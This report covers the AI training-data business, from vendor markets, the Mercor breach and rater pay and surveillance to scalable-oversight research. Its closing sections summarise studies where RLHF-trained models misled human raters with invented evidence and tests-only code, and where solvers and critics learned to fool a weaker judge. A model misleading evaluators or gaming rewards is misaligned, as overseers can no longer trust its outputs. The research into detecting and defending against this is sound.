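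Buyers increasingly test data by training one version of a model with it and another without it, then comparing the two. 虎嗅 reports that Chinese developers permanently blacklist vendors whose data doesn't help. The test can be unfair to vendors, since a batch that helps one developer's model may do nothing for another's. But buyers have good reason to check. Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher cited by 虎嗅, says many small Chinese vendors sell material that a model wrote and a person only glanced at.

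Personal connections can matter as much as test results, because a vendor that learns early what a developer wants has time to find experts and prepare samples. 虎嗅 also repeats reports that some vendors promised shares to people who influence purchasing decisions.

### The March 2026 breach

Attackers breached Mercor through malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular third-party library that connects programs to AI models. *Mercor breach what leaked about AI training* (2026) traces the breach to 19 March, when the attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. They used credentials stolen in that attack to publish the malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March, which were online for only about 40 minutes.

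Huang and Wang put the stolen data at 4 terabytes. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and hadn't resumed it by late July. A vendor's files can include the tasks and grading criteria of several competing developers. These show in plain language what each developer thinks its models do badly, and a rival could train on them directly.

Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, called the leak "Billions and billions of value and a major national security issue", because Chinese developers could now get training data from every major American developer. This was an investor's reaction, and it doesn't show that anyone has trained on the files. But ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* also treats specialised data as one of the main American advantages in AI, and the breach as a threat to that advantage.

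Mercor lost an important customer, Meta, because of the breach, but it kept growing. Sacra puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $760 million at the end of 2025, so the figure had more than doubled by June. Developers who need specialists quickly may have few vendors to choose from, which limits how severely they can punish one for poor security.

### The Chinese market

Many Chinese developers spent the past two years cheaply training their models on the output of stronger ones. 虎嗅 argues that this left China with too few vendors of expert work when demand rose in 2026. Prices are now high. Huang and Wang report 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of someone doing a complex job. UniPat, a vendor less than a year old, was reportedly in talks in September to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5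 billion.

Chinese developers also buy from American vendors. In August 2026, Forbes reported that China's six largest labs together spend roughly $500 million a year on these vendors. The estimate came from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

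Known sales account for only part of the $500 million. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk puts these sales at about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue and at least $50 million a year for AfterQuery, another American vendor. At Mercor's June rate, 2% is about $40 million a year, so the two together would make up less than a fifth of the total. 虎嗅 puts China's entire budget for core high-end data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million. The Forbes figure may include simpler labelling work, but the gap suggests that both numbers are rough.

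Mercor has published one example of what such data can do for a Chinese model. It trained a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open model, on 1,928 tasks prepared by its specialists. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share the model completed at the first attempt rose from 16% to 27%. Mercor was testing its own product, and it didn't mention a sale to Alibaba. But ChinaTalk has reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold Alibaba training environments for software engineering.

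The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China but not sales of training data. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that the government could use existing law to stop the data sales. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants vendors with US government contracts to stop helping Chinese companies on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to China's military, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026).

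In December, the founders of two rival vendors, Scale and Micro1, also attacked Mercor over its Chinese sales, Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Mercor could give up that revenue fairly easily today, but it seems to want more. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more customers there, including Chinese developers.

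## What are the working conditions of AI trainers?

Some AI trainers are part-time employees of outsourcing firms and earn about $15 an hour. Others are doctors, lawyers or bankers who freelance for a few weeks at several times that rate. Many in both groups work for a vendor or subcontractor rather than for the company whose model they train.

Nobody knows how many AI trainers there are. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the number of freelancers on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, at more than 900,000. That figure probably includes many people who have an account but no current work, since Mercor, which counts people active each week, has about 30,000.

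WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 data workers on European platforms. Many were highly educated despite the low pay. They often had trouble getting ordinary jobs because they were migrants or were caring for relatives.

### What the work pays

| Work | Date | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Content labelling in Kenya for OpenAI | Reported in 2023 | Under $2 |
| US data workers, part-time employees | 2025 | $14.60 (median) |
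| US data workers, independent contractors | 2025 | $20.50 (median) |
| US data workers, full-time employees | 2025 | $21 (median) |
| Mercor's experts | October 2025 | $85 (average) |
| Some specialist gigs | February 2026 | $1,000 |

The Kenyan figure comes from an investigation by *Time* magazine, which *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) recounts. Workers at Sama, a San Francisco-based outsourcing company, classified text about violence, child abuse and self-harm. They weren't choosing between responses, so their pay is not a direct guide to what raters earned. *Time* reported that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, so workers received at most 16% of the price, compared with about two-thirds at Mercor.

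The $1,000 rate comes from a headline in Advisor Perspectives and applies only to some workers. Mercor's average is a better guide to specialist pay, though it too describes only one vendor.

The three US medians come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the campaign group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company. Between April and July 2025, the two organizations surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Some rated chatbot answers, while others rated search results, moderated content or wrote technical documents.

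The union and its partner recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints were probably more likely to answer, and the percentages can't be applied to the whole workforce. Some of the study's figures are also inconsistent. Its summary gives 87% as the share of workers who regularly get tasks they aren't trained for, but the detailed answers add up to 83%, even counting people who said it happened about once a month.

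### From the advertised rate to real earnings

Advertised pay usually covers only time spent on tasks. A worker's real hourly earnings are

advertised rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

The typical respondent to the union survey was paid for 29 hours a week at $15 an hour. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for that time. At $15 an hour, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid hours of waiting earns an average of $11.76 an hour.

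AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a higher estimate of 7.8 unpaid hours for every 14.8 paid hours, or about 34% of the total. At that ratio, pay of $15 an hour falls to $9.82 when unpaid hours are counted.

Training and tests add to the unpaid hours. In the union survey, 56% of independent contractors got no pay for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Just over half of all respondents got no pay for qualifying tests, and one former Outlier worker pointed out that people can pass a test and still receive no tasks. Only 22 respondents had ever worked out their real hourly pay, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point, though people who suspect they are underpaid are more likely to calculate it.

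Time limits can also leave workers unpaid for some of their work. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. On some Outlier projects, a task that ran past its limit expired and the worker earned nothing for it. One such project gave workers two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and paid them only if they succeeded.

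A high rate can still produce a low income. Suppose a specialist paid $85 an hour spends six unpaid hours on interviews and tests, and the project ends after 16 hours of work. Counting the unpaid hours, the specialist still earns a good rate of about $62 an hour, but if no other project appears that month, the month's income is $1,360.

### Insecurity, and why people stay

The journalist Josh Dzieza investigated specialists' working conditions for The Verge in 2026, drawing on interviews with more than 30 workers. The Online Journalism Awards' *The Invisible Labor of AI* describes two stories about Mercor, one of which Dzieza reported with Hayden Field. Katya, the writer whose Mercor project stopped after two days, appears in this reporting. Such interviews show in detail how a project can end without warning, but not how often this happens.

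Raters on lower pay also fear losing their accounts. In the union survey, 31% of respondents said a vendor had suspended them, and 88% of those went without pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker appealed and received what looked like an automated reply, then got the account back three months later because a manager stepped in. AlgorithmWatch reports a similar case in India, where an Outlier worker who had earned $20 to $30 comparing chatbot answers received a suspension notice instead of the money.

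Yet many workers want to keep these jobs. They can work from home and choose their hours, which matters to people who are ill or looking after someone. About a third of respondents to the union survey had a disability. One had moved to online work after catching Covid three times at an on-campus job. Some had made friends with their remote colleagues. Business Report's *How today's AI trainers could be tomorrow's displaced workers* describes Mercor's work as lucrative side income for professionals in a cooling job market.

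Despite the flexibility of the work, a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer. The workers who valued flexibility mostly wanted better pay and clearer rules, and some of them could be worse off if a reform took away their control over their hours.

### Employees or contractors?

In the United States, employees are entitled to a minimum wage and, in most cases, overtime pay. Independent contractors aren't, so vendors save money by classifying workers as contractors. Three large vendors face lawsuits for allegedly misclassifying workers in this way.

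| Vendor and filing date | Main claim | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, December 2024 | Scale controlled its contractors as if they were employees | $12.5 million settlement, with preliminary court approval |
| Surge AI, May 2025 | Annotators went without minimum wage, overtime and breaks | Proposed class action in a California court |
| Mercor, May 2026 | Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits | In June 2026, Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration |

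Steve McKinney, a former Scale worker, accused the company of taking periodic screenshots of workers' computers, cutting their pay when tasks overran and moving them to worse-paid projects without notice. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains the California test at issue in the case. The law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things:

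1. The worker is free from the company's control.
2. The work falls outside the company's usual business.
3. The worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

Scale would have had particular trouble with the second point, because producing labelled data is its usual business. But Scale denied liability and settled before trial, so the case didn't decide whether AI trainers are employees. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, has an interest in presenting the settlement as a warning to other vendors.

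Scale has faced other cases, including one in which Outlier workers said they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support, a complaint much like those from Kenya. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that the US Department of Labor dropped its own investigation of the company in May 2025.

The plaintiff in the Surge case argues that the company deliberately misclassified its annotators, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) describes the Texas case against Mercor. The company replies that the worker must arbitrate the claim, according to *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026). Arbitration is private, and agreements that require it often prevent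 workers from suing as a group. If Mercor wins on this point, the court may never consider whether its contractors are really employees.

Employee status would help most with unpaid waiting and training. It would make less difference to the pay of a specialist who earns $85 an hour, and some low-paid workers could lose their jobs as a result. Kirn Gill, a Telus rater in Missouri who earned $14 an hour, expected to be let go when the state's minimum wage rose to $15.

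### Monitoring and the noyb complaints

On 27 October 2026, noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, each on behalf of one Outlier worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to those in France, Italy and the Netherlands (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead.

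noyb makes three accusations:

- **Tracking.** Outlier's website ran tools that sent details of workers' activity to other companies, including LinkedIn and Facebook. In the French case, noyb alleges that one tool recorded cursor movements and typing.
- **Identity checks.** Workers repeatedly had to submit identity documents and video of their faces to a verification company, Persona.
- **Unanswered requests.** Scale didn't reply when workers asked to see the data it held about them.

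Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". In a statement to Reuters, summarised in EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the company said that it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. It said its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect customers' secrets and ensure accurate payment. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when they became public.

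Scale does have fraud to prevent. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* uncovered a black market in accounts for Outlier and similar platforms. Outlier pays according to local wages, so someone in a poorer country can earn much more through a European account. The developer then gets labels from a person the vendor never tested. Identity checks address this problem directly, but it is less clear why preventing fraud would require telling Facebook which page a worker is viewing.

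Scale also has a screen-monitoring tool, separate from the trackers in the complaints. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) examined the company's August 2026 notice about it. On some projects, the tool captures the worker's screen about once a minute, including any visible private messages. Scale normally deletes the images after seven days. Automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, and in severe cases a single image is enough.

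Workers switch the tool on themselves, but those who refuse can't do paid work on projects that require it. This makes it doubtful that their consent meets the GDPR's requirement that it be freely given. In its notice, Scale avoids this issue by relying instead on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. In its public reply, by contrast, Scale emphasised consent, although that reply covered its data practices more broadly.

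Collecting so much personal data also creates a risk if a vendor suffers a breach, as Mercor did in March 2026. Bindley (2026), in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring*, reported that by April Mercor was facing lawsuits over its handling of contractors' data.

### How working conditions reach the labels

A rater who reads 240 words a minute needs five minutes to read two 600-word answers, so a five-minute limit leaves no time to check a fact, write a justification or reread the better answer. In the union survey, 69% of respondents had jobs with estimated times for each task, and more than half of this group said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. Skipping is better than guessing, but it may leave long and difficult prompts with fewer labels than easy ones.

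Raters who fear removal can end up reporting what they expect others to choose. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, and the vendor removes people who often disagree with the majority. A rater who prefers B but can guess the majority view is safer picking A. If everyone does this, the vendor records perfect agreement, and the reward model learns a much stronger preference for A than raters really have. One Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without any had lowered their score. Managers discouraged appeals and recommended doing more tasks to raise the average score.

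Unclear guidelines make guessing more common. Only 14% of respondents in the union survey thought the standards for keeping their job were completely clear. A fact-checker in Florida said the instructions changed three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work. Labels collected under different versions of the instructions also mix different criteria, and the reward model is trained on them without information about which version applied.

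A developer's policy sometimes lowers the standard of rating. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage Gemini's raters to skip specialist content they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training could then rate a medical answer highly for its clear writing and miss a wrong dose.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that poor conditions lead to riskier AI systems. This is plausible, but their evidence is workers' reports of their own accuracy. They didn't test the labels or any model trained on them. Wu's label-flipping experiment is separate evidence that bad labels harm reward models, but no one seems to have published an experiment that changes raters' pay or time limits and then measures the resulting model. Developers also discard many inconsistent labels, so some of the harm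 is probably wasted money rather than worse models.

### Raters who secretly use AI

A rater who earns a fixed amount per task can earn more per hour by having a chatbot do the work. At $5 a task, finishing in 5 minutes instead of 15 raises hourly pay from $20 to $60. Strict time limits make this more tempting, and vendors usually can't see what a rater does on a second device.

The best-known measurement of how often crowd workers use AI to do their tasks is *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West. They paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to shorten the abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that the workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries, based on records of typing and pasting and a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries.

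In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues found that the rate of AI use was about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another. Discouraging AI use also reduced the number of essential keywords in the summaries.

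In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of people surveyed on a popular online research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The true rate could be higher, since some people may not admit to it.

All three studies measured writing tasks, which chatbots make much faster. Raters may use AI less when choosing between two short answers, because that takes little effort, but such use is harder to detect because a click leaves no text to analyse. The risk of AI use is greater for justifications, model answers and rubrics, which take longer to write and which developers buy at specialist prices.

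Suppose 30% of raters secretly paste each comparison into the same chatbot and copy its answer. If three raters label each pair, at least two of them will have copied the answer for about 22% of pairs, so the chatbot's answer becomes the majority label for those pairs. The developer, meanwhile, is paying for human judgement and believes that three people decided independently.

When raters secretly use AI, their labels may not get worse by ordinary measures, since a good LLM judge can be more accurate than a hurried rater. But developers also use human labels to check AI judges, and secret AI use is more damaging there than honest mistakes. If raters copy from a model like the judge under test, their labels will agree with it even where both are wrong. Veselovsky and colleagues showed that AI use makes the data more uniform, but its effect on a finished reward model is still an inference.

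Hidden test pairs do little to catch raters who use chatbots, because a chatbot will usually get an easy pair right. Screen monitoring can catch a chatbot in another tab but not one on a phone. Paying raters for their time instead of per task weakens the incentive to rush, provided the vendor doesn't remove the slowest raters.

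## Can people still judge work they could not do themselves?

When a rater can't follow a medical argument or a long program, the preference label records only which answer looks right to them, so training rewards the model for producing answers that look right. Better pay and more time help only up to a point, because some work requires knowledge the rater doesn't have. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

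### Training a model to convince raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, a model answered a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. The researchers compared ratings of answers the models gave before and after reinforcement learning.

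| Task and source of the reward | Change in raters' approval | Share of wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. After training, the models invented evidence or quoted the stories selectively. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests students tended to try.

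In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that flaws in the training setup caused much of this. The code cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story. Under these conditions, a model can earn more reward only by sounding convincing. When the critics reran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design, because human evaluation often has the same limits. The critics didn't repeat the human ratings or rerun the programming task, where the code also cut off about a third of the prompts.

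The experiment is good evidence that training can make wrong answers more persuasive to real people when the reward can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. It can't show how often this happens in deployed models, which are far larger than the experiment's 7-billion-parameter models and are normally given the whole document. But if raters don't have the knowledge to judge an answer, a reward model trained on their labels has much the same limitation as one that wasn't given the story.

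### When is checking easier than producing?

A sudoku can take half an hour to solve but only a minute to check. RLHF relies on checking being easier than solving, and the difference is greatest when the answer contains everything needed to confirm it.

The gap in difficulty between judging work and doing it is much narrower when a rater has to rule out hidden errors. A rater can reject a report after finding one mistake, but has to be confident that there are none before approving it. If a report makes 50 factual claims, one of them false, and the rater has time to check ten at random, the rater has an 80% chance of missing the false one.

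Sometimes checking work takes as much effort as doing it. A rater can't tell whether a summary of a 300-page contract omits the crucial clause without reading the contract. Advice about which research to fund may take years to prove right or wrong. Training makes the problem worse, because it removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they don't. *When does debate help a weak judge?* compares this to paying an expert according to how good the answer looks to a non-expert. On small tasks, a persuasive answer is often a good one, but this becomes less true as the work gets harder to inspect.

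*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier research in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. The main proposals for scalable oversight therefore use models to help with the checking.

### Assistants that help people evaluate

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed extending reward models to tasks that people can't judge unaided. Their method, recursive reward modelling, works in stages, which the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes:

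1. People train a first model with ordinary feedback, on tasks they can judge.
2. That model helps people evaluate a harder task, and their assisted judgements train a second model.
3. The second model helps with a still harder task, and the process repeats.

For a long report on a new drug, one assistant might check the citations and another rerun the statistics, leaving the rater to weigh the results. But errors can build up across stages. If each of five stages independently introduced errors into 5% of judgements, only about 77% would be unaffected.

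There is little evidence on the full process, but researchers have tested parts of it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a model split hard questions into about nine subtasks each and passed the ones where its confidence was lowest to people. Accuracy was 25 points higher than for people working unaided on questions about long stories, but 42 points lower on graduate-level science. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions across eight datasets. Splitting the work did not improve results on three tests of spotting deception. In one case, the model divided a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of which covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

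An AI critic, a simpler kind of assistant, points to a possible mistake so the rater can check one claim instead of searching the whole answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find faults in code. To get code with known mistakes, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT's reward model.

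| Reviewer | How complete the reviews were | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Least complete | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much more complete | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in over 80% on code with inserted bugs. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more serious than the errors people had already caught in ChatGPT's code, so the higher figure may not carry over to ordinary work.

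OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem, and a persuasive critique may have swayed the contractors. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether better reviews lead to a better policy, which would have required training policies with and without the critic's help.

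### When assistance misleads raters

An AI assistant can also lead a rater to abandon a correct judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had online raters check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, against 75.1% for individual raters. People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the team tried different kinds of assistance on those.

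| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no assistance |

Raters deferred to the AI's verdict when they saw it alongside the AI's reasoning. Quoted evidence helped them without causing this deference. Accuracy was 91.3% when the AI's verdict was used for sentences where it was confident and people judged the rest with quoted evidence, compared with 89.3% when those people had no assistance.

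Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the raters who saw evidence took part later and many could have done the task before. In a later round, when raters had more practice, the combined system reached 90.3% and seeing evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall. A developer would therefore need to keep retesting an assistant as its raters improve.

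In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually right. After discussing the questions with it, they answered 71% correctly, while the AI alone scored 75%. People who first read the AI's arguments for both answers did better on the questions it got wrong, although their overall improvement could have been due to chance. In a second experiment, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

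Overall accuracy can hide this kind of deference. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who approves everything is 90% accurate, but training can't improve the model using labels that are all the same. The more important measure is how many of the model's errors the rater catches.

Xu and colleagues found little sign of this when they showed people a model's two most likely answers to hard questions. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But the gain was 17.4 points where the model's first choice was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Like the other two studies, this one used online participants rather than specialists, who might know things the model doesn't.

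### Does debate help the judge?

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. If one debater claims that boiled eggs keep for four weeks, the other can quote a source showing that the figure is for raw eggs. The judge then only has to check that quotation. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth.

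The best-known positive result is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read, and software checked whether the debaters' quotations were real.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, assigned the wrong answer half the time | 78% | 54% |
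| A debate | 88% | 76% |

When the judges were models, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive lone advisers led to less accurate ones. However, the debates also gave the judge passages from a text it had never seen. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that judges who lacked the text did better with debate than by answering directly, but results were mixed when judges had the same information as the debaters.

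Elasky and colleagues gave a judge code and logic puzzles and let it see the whole problem. One model proposed an answer, and a second model, the critic, could agree or object. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

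People may benefit more from debate than model judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Advice from a single adviser brought no improvement, but that group started at 51% and so had fewer mistakes to correct. A weighted vote among several human judges reached 65.3%. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

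A model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with and without a critic, using a weaker model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic, played by the same model, earned 0.25. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near the peak when the critic was present. Rewarding correct answers directly gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

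The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs, its objections grew longer until it won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but the limit could stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Debate may fail on harder questions even when both sides argue well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) warns that the best arguments on each side may be too complex for the judge, leaving a stalemate. Debate also needs debaters that really oppose each other, which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges its experiments assume.

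### What people still have to judge

How much human judgement a task needs depends on how much of the answer software can check.

| Work | What software can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement matches the intended question |
| Tested code | Whether it passes the tests | Whether the tests cover what matters |
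| Medical or legal advice | Whether quotations and references are real | Whether the advice suits this person |
| Research direction | Whether a trial experiment worked | Whether the question is worth pursuing |
| Long report | Calculations and individual quotations | What is missing, and whether the conclusion follows |

For the first two kinds of work, people can judge correctness by checking the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof or program, instead of reading every line. The other three still depend heavily on human judgement, and the evidence for scalable oversight is weakest there. Researchers need to know the right answer to measure whether a method works, so they mostly test questions that have one. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that their findings extend to work such as experiment design.

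Developers could extend these tests to long reports by inserting known errors, as OpenAI did with code. They could change a figure or remove an important objection, then measure how often raters notice with and without an assistant. The results would be weak evidence of whether raters can recognise a poor research direction, because nobody knows in advance which directions will fail.

Jain and colleagues argue that people remain the authority on their own preferences, however capable AI becomes. But many choices also depend on facts. A patient can rightly care most about avoiding side effects but pick the wrong treatment because a persuasive answer misstated the risks. An assistant could help the patient avoid that mistake by showing them the trial results, without telling them which risks to accept.
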